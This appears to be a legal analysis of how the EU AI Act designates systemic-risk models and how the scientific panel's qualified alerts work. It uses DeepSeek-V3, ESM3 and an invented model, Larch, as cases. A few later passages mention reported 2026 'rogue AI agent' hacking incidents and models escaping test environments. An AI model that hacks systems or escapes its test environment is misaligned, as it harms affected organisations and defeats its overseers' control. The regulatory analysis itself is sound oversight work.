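DeepSeek-V3 can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject, so it is clearly a general-purpose model. The formula based on parameters gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. With the Commission's example figures for the H100 and 50% utilisation, those hours amount to about 5 × 10^24 operations. The second estimate is about 50% higher than the first, but both are below the threshold.

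DeepSeek-V3's benchmark results are the strongest argument for designating it. DeepSeek reported 75.9% on MMLU-Pro against 72.6% for GPT-4o, and 59.1% against 49.9% on GPQA-diamond. If the Commission had used GPT-4o as its reference, as Hobbhahn and colleagues do in their illustration, DeepSeek-V3 would probably have qualified when it was released. But OpenAI's o1, released the same month, was well ahead of both on GPQA-diamond. The case would have been much weaker with o1 as the reference, and the Act leaves the choice of reference to the Commission.

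Compute is an even weaker guide to what developers can do with the model afterwards. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training the V3 base model further to reason through problems step by step. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA-diamond. DeepSeek later reported that the further training took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. That training would add little under the compute criterion but produce a large gain under the benchmark criterion.

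The modalities of a text-only model give no special reason to designate it. Applying the reach criteria would require figures that outsiders do not have. DeepSeek can count the registered users of its own chatbot and API, but other companies can also host the model, and only they know how many of their customers use it. The Commission would have to collect the numbers from each company, much as Röttger and colleagues propose.

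Timing would also have been a problem, because the designation rules did not apply until August 2025, eight months after DeepSeek-V3's release. By then newer models had overtaken it, and a designation based on capabilities would now have to compare it with much stronger systems. If a future open-weight model matches the leading models of its time with less than 10^25 training operations, the benchmark evidence for designating it will be strongest in its first months, so the Commission would need to act quickly.

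### ESM3

ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user provides some of this information and the model predicts the rest, which makes it useful for designing new proteins. The 1.4-billion-parameter version is free to download for non-commercial use, while EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions only through an API with safety filters.

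Qureshi and colleagues rely mainly on two criteria. Annex XIII expressly mentions biological sequences, and published research presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design. They also compare ESM3's abilities with the seven steps of a biological attack and conclude that the model could make four of them easier. They describe these ratings as subjective and have not validated them by measurement. Other researchers they cite think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale has said that it left viral sequences out of the open version's training data, which weakens the case for designating that version.

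Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest model, but the figure almost certainly belongs to the largest. One pass through 771 billion tokens would take the 98-billion-parameter model about 4.5 × 10^23 operations, so the reported total corresponds to two or three passes. The 1.4-billion-parameter model would need about 165. If compute scales with size, the smallest model used only about 1.5 × 10^22 operations. That is below even the Commission's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, which Qureshi and colleagues say the smallest model exceeds by an order of magnitude.

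The larger obstacle is that Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot use Annex XIII to designate a model that is not general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines tie generality to language because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects, and ESM3 does none of these in human language. The guidelines also list a model trained specifically to model physical systems as an example of one that is not general-purpose, and Qureshi and colleagues accept that this is close to ESM3's profile.

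They reply that the Act itself is less strict. It defines generality by "a wide range of distinct tasks" and does not rule out a wide range within one field. ESM3 can generate new sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fold into a given shape and annotate functions. Recital 98 also treats models as displaying significant generality if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained with self-supervision on large amounts of data. The Annex's mention of biological sequences suggests that lawmakers were not thinking only of chatbots, though it could equally refer to a general model that also handles sequences.

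Burden and colleagues offer a different test of generality, which ESM3 would probably also fail. They propose four abilities as a minimum: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Evaluators would rate test questions by how much of each ability they demand, then find the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time. They could average the four results or require a minimum in several of them, but Burden and colleagues do not set a pass mark. The method allows for different modalities, but applying it to ESM3 would require protein tasks that measure abilities such as logical reasoning, and it is not clear that such tasks are possible.

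Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate the model, preferably after revising its guidelines. EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its published guidelines or justify a departure from them, so the provider could use the current guidelines to challenge a designation made before they were revised. Another option is to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models whether or not they were general-purpose. That would address the problem directly but require new legislation.

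The Commission has the legal power to designate a language model like DeepSeek-V3, but it would have to settle on a reference model and gather evidence in time. For ESM3, even excellent evidence of danger might not be enough to support designation.

### The missing public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property. It sets no deadline. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of such a list or of any designation, whether for an unnotified model or under Annex XIII.

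The duty to publish a list covers all systemic-risk models, including those that providers have notified because the models crossed the compute threshold, so the lack of designations does not explain why there is no list. Trade secrets might justify leaving out technical details, but a model's name is rarely secret once it is on the market.

A public list would help outsiders spot models the Commission had missed. Without one, a researcher who suspects that a capable model is in the wrong tier cannot tell whether its provider has notified the Commission, the Commission has accepted arguments against classification, or nobody has looked at it.

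## What a qualified alert is and when the panel may issue one

Under Article 90, only the scientific panel can send the Commission a qualified alert, so an outside researcher who thinks a model is in the wrong tier would have to persuade panel members to take up the matter.

Under Article 90(1), as the European Commission reproduces it, the panel may issue an alert where it has "reason to suspect" one of two things:

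- under point (a), that a general-purpose AI model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- under point (b), that a general-purpose AI model meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk tier.

The Act does not name the two types of alert, but "risk alert" is a reasonable name for one under point (a), which concerns danger, and "classification alert" for one under point (b), which concerns legal status. Article 90 does not stop the panel from relying on both points in one alert.

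### Risk alerts and classification alerts

The Act does not define "concrete", "identifiable" or "at Union level". On a natural reading, the panel has to point to something a particular model does and explain how it could cause harm beyond a single company or locality. Tests in which one model repeatedly broke into software that many European hospitals use would probably be enough, but a general worry that language models help criminals would not.

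The Act is less clear about whether the risk must be a "systemic risk" in its technical sense. The heading of Article 90 refers to systemic risks, as does the list of the panel's tasks in Article 68(3) (Springlex, 2024). Point (a) refers only to a risk, as does the European Commission's *Recital 163*. This matters for older models, because Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If point (a) has the same limit, the panel could not issue a risk alert about an outdated image model that people across Europe use to make fake nude pictures.

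The wording of point (a) favours the broader reading, since lawmakers had a defined term available and did not use it there. But a risk alert about such a model might achieve little, because its provider would have only the duties in Article 53, leaving the Commission few safety obligations to enforce.

The panel may issue a classification alert if a model appears to match the most advanced models, without identifying any danger. According to recital 113, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, alerts are meant to make the AI Office aware of models that "should possibly be classified" as systemic-risk models.

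### How much suspicion is enough

The panel needs much less evidence for an alert than the Commission needs for a decision. Suppose a company has not notified a model, and one of its engineers mentions at a conference that training took 8 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With the peak speed that the Commission uses in its own example, the total is

2.85 × 10^25 × U operations,

where U is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieved. At 50% utilisation, training took about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. At anything below about 35%, the total falls under the 10^25 threshold. An outsider does not know the true figure, but a total above the threshold is plausible enough to suspect. Before holding the company to the upper-tier duties, the Commission would want the training records.

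The gap is wider when the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII. The Commission must conclude that the model is equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities, while the panel only needs a reason to think that the Commission might reach that conclusion. The panel could issue an alert because a new model scores close to the leading models on several public benchmarks, without first deciding which model should serve as the reference.

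The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), offers a comparison because it added three similar standards to the Act:

| Who suspects | Standard | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach | It may open an investigation |
| A national authority | "Well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach | It may ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months |
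| A national authority | "Reason to suspect" a breach | It may ask the AI Office to assess the matter |

The wording for national authorities suggests that the duty to respond is firmer when the suspicion is better founded. The panel's standard matches the lowest of the three. The comparison has limits, since the rules for national authorities concern AI systems and lawmakers wrote them two years after Article 90. The panel's low standard also comes with a short deadline, as the AI Office must process a qualified alert within two weeks.

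A low standard is reasonable because an alert does not change the provider's duties and the panel often has to work from public information. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the AI Office to provide a secure interface through which the panel can correct, modify or withdraw an alert, so the European Commission evidently expected some alerts to contain mistakes.

According to the Implementing Regulation's preamble, a majority of the panel must support an alert because of the possible consequences for providers. This majority requirement is therefore the main safeguard against careless accusations, although the experts must also give proper reasons.

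### What an alert contains and where the evidence comes from

Article 90(3) requires the panel to give reasons and to include at least:

- a point of contact for the model's provider;
- a description of the relevant facts and the reasons for the alert;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including information it gathered on its own initiative.

The panel does not have to accuse the provider of breaking the law, estimate the probability of harm or ask for a particular measure. It also does not have to name the point of Article 90(1) it relies on, although a reasoned alert would be hard to write without doing so.

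Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time without the AI Office's permission. They can read technical reports, run their own tests on models they can access, and talk to other researchers. If at least three members want a hearing with outside stakeholders, the Chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise one. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, so a hearing about one company's model could reveal the panel's suspicions before the panel votes on an alert.

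Obtaining a provider's internal documents is harder. Under Recital 163, the panel should be able to ask the Commission to demand them, and the Implementing Regulation sets the conditions. The rapporteur, the member leading the task, must make the request with the authorisation of at least a third of the panel (20 members when all 60 seats are filled) and show that the task is impossible without the documents. The AI Office must process a complete request within two weeks of receiving it and give reasons if it refuses.

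These conditions suit work that the AI Office has commissioned better than alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. The Commission appoints rapporteurs, so members drafting such an alert may have nobody entitled to make the request. The standard for alerts is also low, so if public information already gives the panel reason to suspect something, the AI Office can reply that the panel does not need the documents to issue an alert.

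Even if a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents. The other 57 members would have to vote on the alert without seeing them, and the Implementing Regulation does not specify how much the three may tell the others. The panel may find it easier to agree on alerts that rest mostly on public evidence.

### Which alerts can lead to designation

The Act's provisions on designation differ on which alerts they cover. Under Article 51(1)(b), in the consolidated text from the European Commission, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or "following a qualified alert from the scientific panel", which covers both kinds of alert. Article 52(4), which sets out the procedure, mentions only risk alerts under Article 90(1)(a). It omits alerts about classification, even though it is the procedure for classifying a model by decision.

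A lawyer could defend the text as it stands by arguing that each kind of alert has its own route to designation. A classification alert would cover a model that already meets the conditions for the upper tier but that nobody has notified, and the Commission can designate such a model under Article 52(1). A risk alert would cover a model that looks dangerous but does not clearly meet the conditions, and the Commission can bring it into the tier under Article 52(4).

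A risk alert might not contain the evidence needed to designate a model. Designation under Article 52(4) depends on the Annex XIII criteria, and the panel would normally collect evidence on those criteria for a classification alert. A risk alert might instead consist mainly of evidence about one dangerous use, which the Annex does not list as a criterion.

The more likely explanation is a drafting mistake. Article 51(1)(b) does not distinguish between alerts, and recital 113 describes the whole alert system as a way to find models that may belong in the upper tier. Recital 163 likewise covers models that meet "the criteria that would lead to a classification". EU courts consider a provision's context and purpose as well as its wording, and here the context and purpose suggest that classification alerts should be able to lead to designation.

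Lawmakers have not corrected the reference. In the European Commission's consolidated version of 27 July 2026, Article 52 is unchanged and still refers to Article 90(1)(a). The Digital Omnibus made 43 numbered amendments to the Act, including one described in the preamble as a technical correction, but none changed Articles 51, 52 or 90. This is only weak evidence that lawmakers wanted the present wording, because the Omnibus dealt mainly with AI systems.

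In practice the mistake probably would not stop a designation. Article 52(4) also lets the Commission act on its own initiative, so it can check the evidence in a classification alert and designate the model itself. A provider might object that the Commission had followed the wrong kind of alert, but the Commission does not need an alert to designate a model. The panel can reduce the uncertainty further by also citing point (a) whenever it can show a concrete risk. It should not stretch the facts to do so, since a model can match the most advanced models without anyone having identified a particular danger.

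### A condition that is itself a decision

The wording of Article 90(1)(b), on classification alerts, also raises a problem. It requires the panel to suspect that the model "meets the conditions referred to in Article 51". The condition in Article 51(1)(a) is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the panel can suspect and investigate. But a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(b) through a Commission decision. Read literally, the panel could rely on that condition only if it suspected that the Commission had already designated the model, and by then the alert would be pointless.

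Limiting classification alerts to models with high-impact capabilities is one solution, but the plural "conditions" counts against it. Where lawmakers meant only Article 51(1)(a), as in Article 52(1) and (2), they referred to that point specifically.

It makes more sense to ask whether the model has features that the Commission could base a decision on. Recital 163 supports this because it refers to criteria that "would lead to" classification, which implies that the Commission has not yet decided. On this reading, the panel can issue a classification alert about a model that falls slightly short of the frontier but has equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII.

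Article 90(3)(a) also requires an alert to give the contact details of the provider of the model "with systemic risk concerned". If the model already had to be classified as having systemic risk, the panel could never use an alert to report that a model was missing from that category. By contrast, Article 89(2), on complaints from companies that build on a model, refers only to the provider "of the general-purpose AI model concerned", in the text at ai-act-law.eu. The extra words in Article 90(3)(a) are best read as a loose description of the model under suspicion, because a requirement about an alert's contents is a poor reason to deprive Article 90(1)(b) of its effect.

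### How an alert differs from other warnings

The AI Office can learn about a problem with a model in several other ways. The table compares them with a qualified alert.

| Warning | Who gives it | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | A suspected risk from a model, or its place in the upper tier |
| Advice on classification | The scientific panel | How to classify models, including particular ones |
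| Downstream complaint | A company whose AI system contains the model | A provider's alleged breach of the Act |
| Whistleblower report | Someone with a professional connection to the provider | Wrongdoing or danger that the person knows about from the inside |
| Serious-incident report | The provider of a systemic-risk model | Something that has already gone wrong |

The European Commission lists alerting the AI Office to systemic risks and advising on classification as separate responsibilities of the panel. Members can prepare either an alert or advice on their own initiative. The Implementing Regulation requires the AI Office to evaluate an alert and decide whether to use its powers, but sets no such duty for advice. The panel might therefore advise first, informally or in a published opinion, and issue an alert only if the Office did not act.

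The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but the Implementing Regulation has no express rule on publishing alerts. One could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion because alerting is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), but the text does not settle the question.

A downstream company's complaint must allege an infringement, identify the provisions concerned and give reasons. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the Commission's channel as covering Articles 53 to 55, and the complaint cannot be anonymous. Suppose a software company builds on a model that performs as well as the frontier models but was trained with fewer operations than the threshold. If the model needs a Commission decision to enter the upper tier, its provider has not yet breached Article 55, so the software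 company cannot complain under that article. The panel could issue an alert about the same model without alleging any breach.

Other members of the public have even fewer options. The European Commission's general complaints tool covers certain AI systems, and the Commission tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. An academic or a charity with evidence about a model would have to write to the AI Office informally or interest a panel member in the evidence.

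Whistleblowers can provide evidence that outsiders cannot get, such as a training log. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can use a secure inbox to report anonymously to the AI Office and answer its follow-up questions while remaining anonymous. Their reports do not go to the panel, so a tip about hidden compute would not automatically reach the experts who could issue an alert based on it.

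Incident reports come from providers, and the Act requires them only from those in the upper tier. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official saying that both companies told the Commission about their 2026 hacking incidents before the public learned of them. The panel can issue an alert before there is an incident to report, because it may act on a risk that has not yet caused harm. An alert can also concern a company that has no duty to report.

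### An unnotified model above the threshold

The company whose engineer mentioned 8 million chip-hours is the easiest case for a classification alert. Because of the compute presumption, the panel would only need to explain its estimate and the assumptions behind it, without showing that the model was dangerous.

The cross-reference in Article 52(4) causes no difficulty here, because the Commission could designate the model under Article 52(1). Recital 113 mentions this kind of designation together with the alert system.

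The panel's main difficulty would be finding out, without a public list, whether the provider had notified the model. The sensible first step is to ask the AI Office. If the Office confirms that it knows of the model, an alert about its status adds nothing. If the Office does not answer, the panel can still issue the alert, because it needs only a reason to suspect.

### A capable model below the threshold

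The compute presumption does not apply to an open-weight model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations. But if the model scores within a few points of the leading models on most benchmarks, the panel can issue a classification alert on the ground that it appears to have high-impact or equivalent capabilities.

The drafting problems matter most in this case. The Commission could treat the model as unnotified, but if it relied on Annex XIII, it would have to use Article 52(4), which does not mention classification alerts. The safest course would then be for the Commission to designate the model on its own initiative and use the alert as evidence.

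The panel could avoid the question by adding a risk alert, if it had the evidence. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with a little further training. If testers did this and the model then gave detailed help with attacks on power grids, the panel could cite both points of Article 90(1). If it had only benchmark scores, it would have to rely on the classification ground.

An alert also suits this case because it is quick and benchmark evidence soon goes out of date. The panel can act on early benchmark results and leave the Commission to gather the rest of the evidence, although a majority of the panel must first agree.

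### A classified model with a new danger

Some models that concern the panel will already be in the upper tier. Suppose researchers connect a notified model to laboratory software a year after its release and find that it can plan experiments its provider had judged beyond its abilities. No one disputes the model's status, so a classification alert would be useless. A risk alert would be appropriate, and even the awkward reference to a model "with systemic risk" would be accurate.

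The alert would also have a different aim, to have the Commission check whether the provider is meeting the duties it already owes under Article 55. The provider might have no incident to report, because nobody has yet used the model to cause harm. The panel would not have to prove that the provider had been careless.

The panel has less reason to issue an alert if the AI Office is already investigating the same danger, because it can influence the inquiry without a vote, as it did with its questions about the 2026 hacking incidents. An alert would make more sense if members thought the Office had missed a separate risk or had stopped investigating.

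### A model that only its developer uses

An unreleased model is the hardest case because both grounds in Article 90(1) apply only to a "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(63), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, excludes from that term models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The panel cannot issue an alert about a model covered by this exclusion, however capable or dangerous it is.

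The exclusion depends on whether the developer has released the model and on how the developer uses it. A model that engineers are still training and testing is clearly excluded. The case for excluding an unreleased model that writes code for the company's commercial products every day is weaker. That is ordinary business use, and the model would be doing the same work if the company had bought it from someone else.

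Using an unreleased model as a research assistant is more ambiguous. Suppose a company uses its best internal model to design and run experiments for building the next one. This is research use, so the wording of the exclusion in Article 3(63) seems to cover it. But the exclusion is probably meant to let developers experiment on a model before they sell it, and here they are experimenting on a different model.

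Recital 97 suggests a narrow exclusion from the Act for models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. It would also exclude models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so a frontier model that helps run a company's public services would be hard to exclude. There would still be a good case for excluding a model used only in the laboratory.

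The panel faces a further obstacle if the company never intends to release the model, because a provider is by definition a company that places a model on the market. The European Commission limits its channel for downstream complaints to providers that have done so. Article 90 does not expressly limit alerts in this way, but the panel must give a contact for the model's provider, and a company that only uses a model internally may not count as a provider.

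Under the Commission's guidelines, the panel can still address some unreleased models in its alerts. The guidelines require notification before the main training run, which would make little sense if the Act covered no model until its release. If a company has released a model and keeps a more heavily trained version for its own staff, the panel could also use the guidelines' lifecycle rule to argue that both are versions of one model that is on the market. It would then issue a risk alert about the released model and describe what the internal version can do.

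The argument is weakest for a wholly new model that the company keeps in its laboratory and does not plan to release. The panel probably cannot issue an alert about such a model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The argument is stronger for a model intended for release, because the Commission expects to be notified of it, but a provider could still rely on the wording of Article 3(63) until the release date.

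The Commission may soon have to take a position on whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had raised doubts about this. In early December, Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the AI Office might open formal cases that month or in January. If it does, its reasoning should help the panel judge which unreleased models an alert can cover.

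## From the panel's vote to the Commission's decision

An invented case illustrates how an alert would move through the procedure. A company outside the EU sells access to a closed language model, Larch, through an API. The company says it trained Larch with 7 × 10^24 operations, so the compute presumption does not apply, and it has not notified the Commission. Three members of the scientific panel test Larch and find that it scores within a few points of the leading models on most benchmarks. They want the panel to issue a classification alert because they think Larch belongs in the systemic-risk tier.

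### Starting the alert

Article 7(2) of the Implementing Regulation lets the three members begin on their own initiative, but they would probably have to work unpaid. Article 9 provides payment to rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. For other work, members can recover only travel and some subsistence costs. Most of the panel's 60 members work at universities, so they have to fit unrequested alerts around teaching and research. That favours short alerts that rely on tests the members or their colleagues have already run.

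The three members are also enough to request a hearing, although the Chair can decline to pass the request on. A hearing about Larch would warn its provider. Article 7(5) calls these hearings "thematic", so the members could instead request one on how to assess capable models trained below the threshold. That would reveal less to the provider but also produce less evidence about Larch.

The Commission consulted the public on an earlier version of these rules, its *Draft implementing regulation* (2024), dated 18 October. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, responded with *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024), which proposed requiring the panel to consult civil society, academia and industry before every alert. The final text lets the panel's members decide whether to consult. A duty to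 consult might have given alerts wider support, but it would have slowed them down, and benchmark evidence about a new model loses its value within months.

### Asking for the provider's documents

Benchmarks show what Larch can do. The three members would also like to see the training records, which could show whether the company's compute figure is right. Only the Commission can demand these from the provider, so the panel has to ask it to do so:

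1. The Commission, in consultation with the Chair, appoints one member as rapporteur for the task and two others as contributors.
2. With the authorisation of at least 20 members, the rapporteur sends the AI Office a request that justifies both the need for the documents and their scope.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to assess whether a complete request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
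4. If the AI Office is satisfied, it may prepare a decision, and the Commission then sends the provider a formal request with a deadline.
5. The rapporteur declares in writing that the panel will use the information only for the stated purpose, and describes how it will keep the information confidential.
6. The AI Office gives the rapporteur and the contributors access for a limited time.

The request could fail at several of these steps. The Commission might not appoint a rapporteur for an alert it did not ask for, although members, including the three, can express interest in an appointment. Even when the AI Office finds a request necessary and proportionate, it "may" prepare the decision but does not have to. After the provider hands over the documents, the Office can still refuse access if it foresees risks to data security or confidentiality.

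The Implementing Regulation requires the Office to give reasons only when it finds a request unnecessary or disproportionate. The Office must also report regularly to the Board on the requests it receives and its decisions on them, so member states could notice a pattern of refusals even if the public could not.

The two weeks cover only the Office's assessment. The provider's time to answer is additional, and neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation sets its length.

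The Act contains another mistaken cross-reference. Article 91(3) allows these requests for the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph covers how the Commission selects experts. The tasks are in Article 68(3), which the Commission cites in the Implementing Regulation. Alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, so a rapporteur can request documents to prepare an alert.

In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to the weight the draft gave to trade secrets. It argued that the EU treaties already bind panel members to professional secrecy, so protecting trade secrets should not hinder their work. The Commission kept the references to trade secrets. ICCL has a point, since members also sign a confidentiality declaration and risk dismissal if they break it. But some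 members do research in the same field as the providers, and a researcher cannot easily forget a competitor's training method. Restricting access to three people addresses that concern better than refusing the request would.

In the Larch case, suppose the AI Office refuses, saying that the published benchmark results already give the panel enough reason for suspicion. The three members then go ahead without the training records.

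### Thirty-one votes

Under Article 18(1), an alert requires a decision by at least a simple majority "of the members". The Commission sets the panel's size in its call for candidates. Its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) set the size at 60, so an alert needs at least 31 votes.

Suppose 34 members vote for the Larch alert, 11 vote against and 15 do not vote. The panel adopts the alert. If four of the 34 had been ill and had not voted, it would have failed with 30 votes for and 11 against. A member who abstains or does not reply to the email therefore has the same effect on the result as one who votes against. If only the votes cast counted, 23 of the 45 would have been enough in the first case and 21 of the 41 in the second.

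The Implementing Regulation does not fully specify how to calculate the majority needed for an alert. If four experts resigned and the Commission had not yet replaced them, the natural reading is that the panel would have 56 members and an alert would need 29 votes. The calculation is less clear when members have conflicts of interest. The panel's Secretariat has to identify and manage these conflicts, but the Regulation does not state whether a member who steps aside still counts towards the total. If five members withdrew from the Larch vote and still counted, the alert would need 31 votes from the remaining 55.

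The answer may be in the panel's rules of procedure, which Article 8 requires to cover voting, "including through silence procedure". In a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text and treats everyone who has not objected by a deadline as agreeing. Not voting would then help an alert pass instead of hindering it. With 11 objections, the Larch alert would have the support of 49 members. It would still pass with up to 29 objections, unless the rules allowed a smaller number to stop the procedure.

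Article 8 does not reserve the silence procedure for minor decisions. But the Commission says it requires a majority of all members because an alert can have serious implications for a provider. An alert that reached 31 votes only because some members never opened the email would be inconsistent with that reason, and it would carry less weight with the AI Office. The panel would do better to ask members to vote on alerts and keep the silence procedure for routine matters.

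The panel's rules of procedure must be public, but as of early December there is no public record of them. The panel's page, which the European Commission last updated on 5 November 2026, lists the members and links to their declarations but does not include the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the panel counts members who do not vote.

The AI Office, which receives the alerts, also helps to write these rules for issuing them. It provides the Secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre. The Secretariat proposes the rules, the panel adopts them by simple majority, and the Secretariat has to agree to the result. Article 18(1) also allows the rules to add "more specific procedures" for alerts, which the panel could sensibly use to require a week's notice before a vote. The words "at least a simple majority" might even permit a higher threshold, although the drafting history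 makes that harder to justify.

### How the final rules differ from the 2024 draft

The draft required a qualified majority, meaning one larger than a simple majority. The Future of Life Institute called this threshold unnecessarily high, since an alert does not automatically lead to designation, and warned of deadlock. The Commission lowered the threshold in the final text. Under a two-thirds requirement, for example, the Larch alert would have needed 40 votes and failed with the 34 it received.

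In *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, Bertuzzi (2025) also reported significant changes on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency. The table shows the differences that can be seen in the two organisations' submissions.

| Subject | 2024 draft | Final Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for an alert | Qualified majority | Simple majority of all members |
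| Deadline for the AI Office to process the panel's requests | None | Two weeks |
| Experts' links with providers | No financial or other interests | No employment or contract that could affect independence |
| Who appoints a rapporteur | The Secretariat, in consultation with the Chair | The Commission, in consultation with the Chair |
| Publication of the AI Office's decisions on requests and alerts | Not required | Not required |

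The new rule on links with providers is worded more narrowly. It does not mention shares, for example, although an expert would have to declare any shareholding that others might reasonably think compromised their independence. This could matter in a vote, because a member who owned shares in a competitor of Larch's provider could gain from an alert, and the Secretariat would have to decide how to handle the conflict.

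The lower majority and the deadline both help the panel, but the proposals for more openness mostly failed. ICCL wanted the Commission to publish each decision to grant or refuse a panel request, with reasons. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Commission to publish alerts, without details that would identify the model, and a summary of what the AI Office decided to do about each one. The final Regulation includes none of these measures.

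### When the two weeks start

Under Article 19(2), the AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, starting on the day it has the complete alert. The Office may require more information at any time before its decision, and the alert then does not count as complete until that information arrives.

The wording suggests that the two weeks then start again from the beginning. If the Office asks for information a days after receiving the alert, and the panel takes b days to supply it, the last day for a decision is day

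a + b + 14.

If the Office asks on day 10 for the raw results of the Larch tests and the panel sends them a week later, the decision is due on day 31 instead of day 14.

The Regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask the panel for more information. If the Office waited until the fourteenth day to make each request and the panel took a week to answer, each request would add 21 days, and three would push the deadline back to day 77. The information must "substantiate" the alert, so the Office could not properly ask for irrelevant material. The panel can also protect itself against repeated requests by attaching its raw data and test methods from the start.

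The rule also refers to information from "the requesting member", although an alert comes from the panel as a whole. The drafters seem to have reused a nearly identical sentence about requests for provider documents, which a single rapporteur does make. It is therefore unclear who answers for the panel and whether the answer needs a new vote. The experts who drafted an alert could reasonably send extra data themselves, but another vote would be safer if the answer changed what the alert claimed.

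The table follows the Larch alert from the beginning. The dates are assumptions, except where the Regulation sets a limit.

| Day | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three members start work and ask for a hearing | None |
| 30 | The hearing takes place | None |
| 40 | The Commission appoints a rapporteur | None |
| 47 | The rapporteur, with the backing of 20 members, requests the training records | None |
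| 61 | The AI Office refuses and gives reasons | Two weeks from the complete request |
| 75 | The panel votes 34 to 11 and sends the alert | None |
| 85 | The AI Office asks for the raw test results | Any time before its decision |
| 92 | The panel supplies them | None |
| 106 | Last day for the AI Office's decision | Two weeks from the complete alert |

Most of the delay comes before the alert reaches the AI Office. Without the hearing and the failed request, the three members could have called a vote within a few weeks. Speed matters because Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace the reference model for benchmark comparisons after six months, and more than half of that time has passed by day 106. The Regulation sets no consequence for a missed deadline, so if the Office had not decided by day 106, the alert would remain open.

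### Closing an alert

The AI Office must decide whether to launch measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which cover information requests, evaluations and demands that the provider take action. If it decides not to launch any, Article 19(1) requires it to close the alert but does not require it to give reasons.

The Office does have to give reasons when it refuses other requests, including some from national authorities under the Digital Omnibus, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

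| Request | What the AI Office must do if it declines |
|---|---|
| The panel asks for a provider's documents | Notify the panel and give reasons |
| A national authority asks for the panel's help | Notify the authority and give reasons |
| A national authority, with well-founded suspicions, asks the Office to act on an AI system it supervises | Give reasons within four months |
| The panel issues a qualified alert | Close the alert |

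The contrast is hardest to defend within the panel's own procedures. Twenty members who ask for documents are entitled to an explanation if the Office refuses, but 31 members who issue an alert are not, even though an alert is the more serious step and will usually contain much more reasoning for the Office to respond to.

An explanation could reveal confidential information about the provider or an ongoing investigation, but the Office could leave out the sensitive parts. It faces the same problem when it refuses a document request. Staff time is a better argument for not giving reasons, because two weeks is short for both assessing a technical claim and writing a reasoned reply. National authorities may wait four months for theirs. The Commission could have kept the two-week deadline for the decision and allowed longer for the reasons.

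The Office can explain a closure voluntarily, and its officials meet panel members regularly. The panel can also issue a new alert about the same model. But the panel cannot tell what a better alert would need to contain if it doesn't know whether the Office doubted the Larch benchmarks, thought the model too far behind the frontier or was already looking into it. The lack of reasons also makes it harder to hold the Commission to account.

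### Information requests, evaluations and measures

If the AI Office decides to act on the Larch alert, it must inform the Board before launching any measure. The Secretariat, in consultation with the Chair, must also appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. These three do not have to be the members who wrote the alert.

The mildest formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation the provider has to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. Before sending it, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which gives the company a chance to explain itself.

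The Office can send many such requests at once. In August 2026, according to Mondaq, one of its first two sets of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Office did not need an alert to send those requests, nor does it need one to write to Larch's provider about compliance.

A provider that ignores a request, or intentionally or negligently gives a false answer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €60 million.

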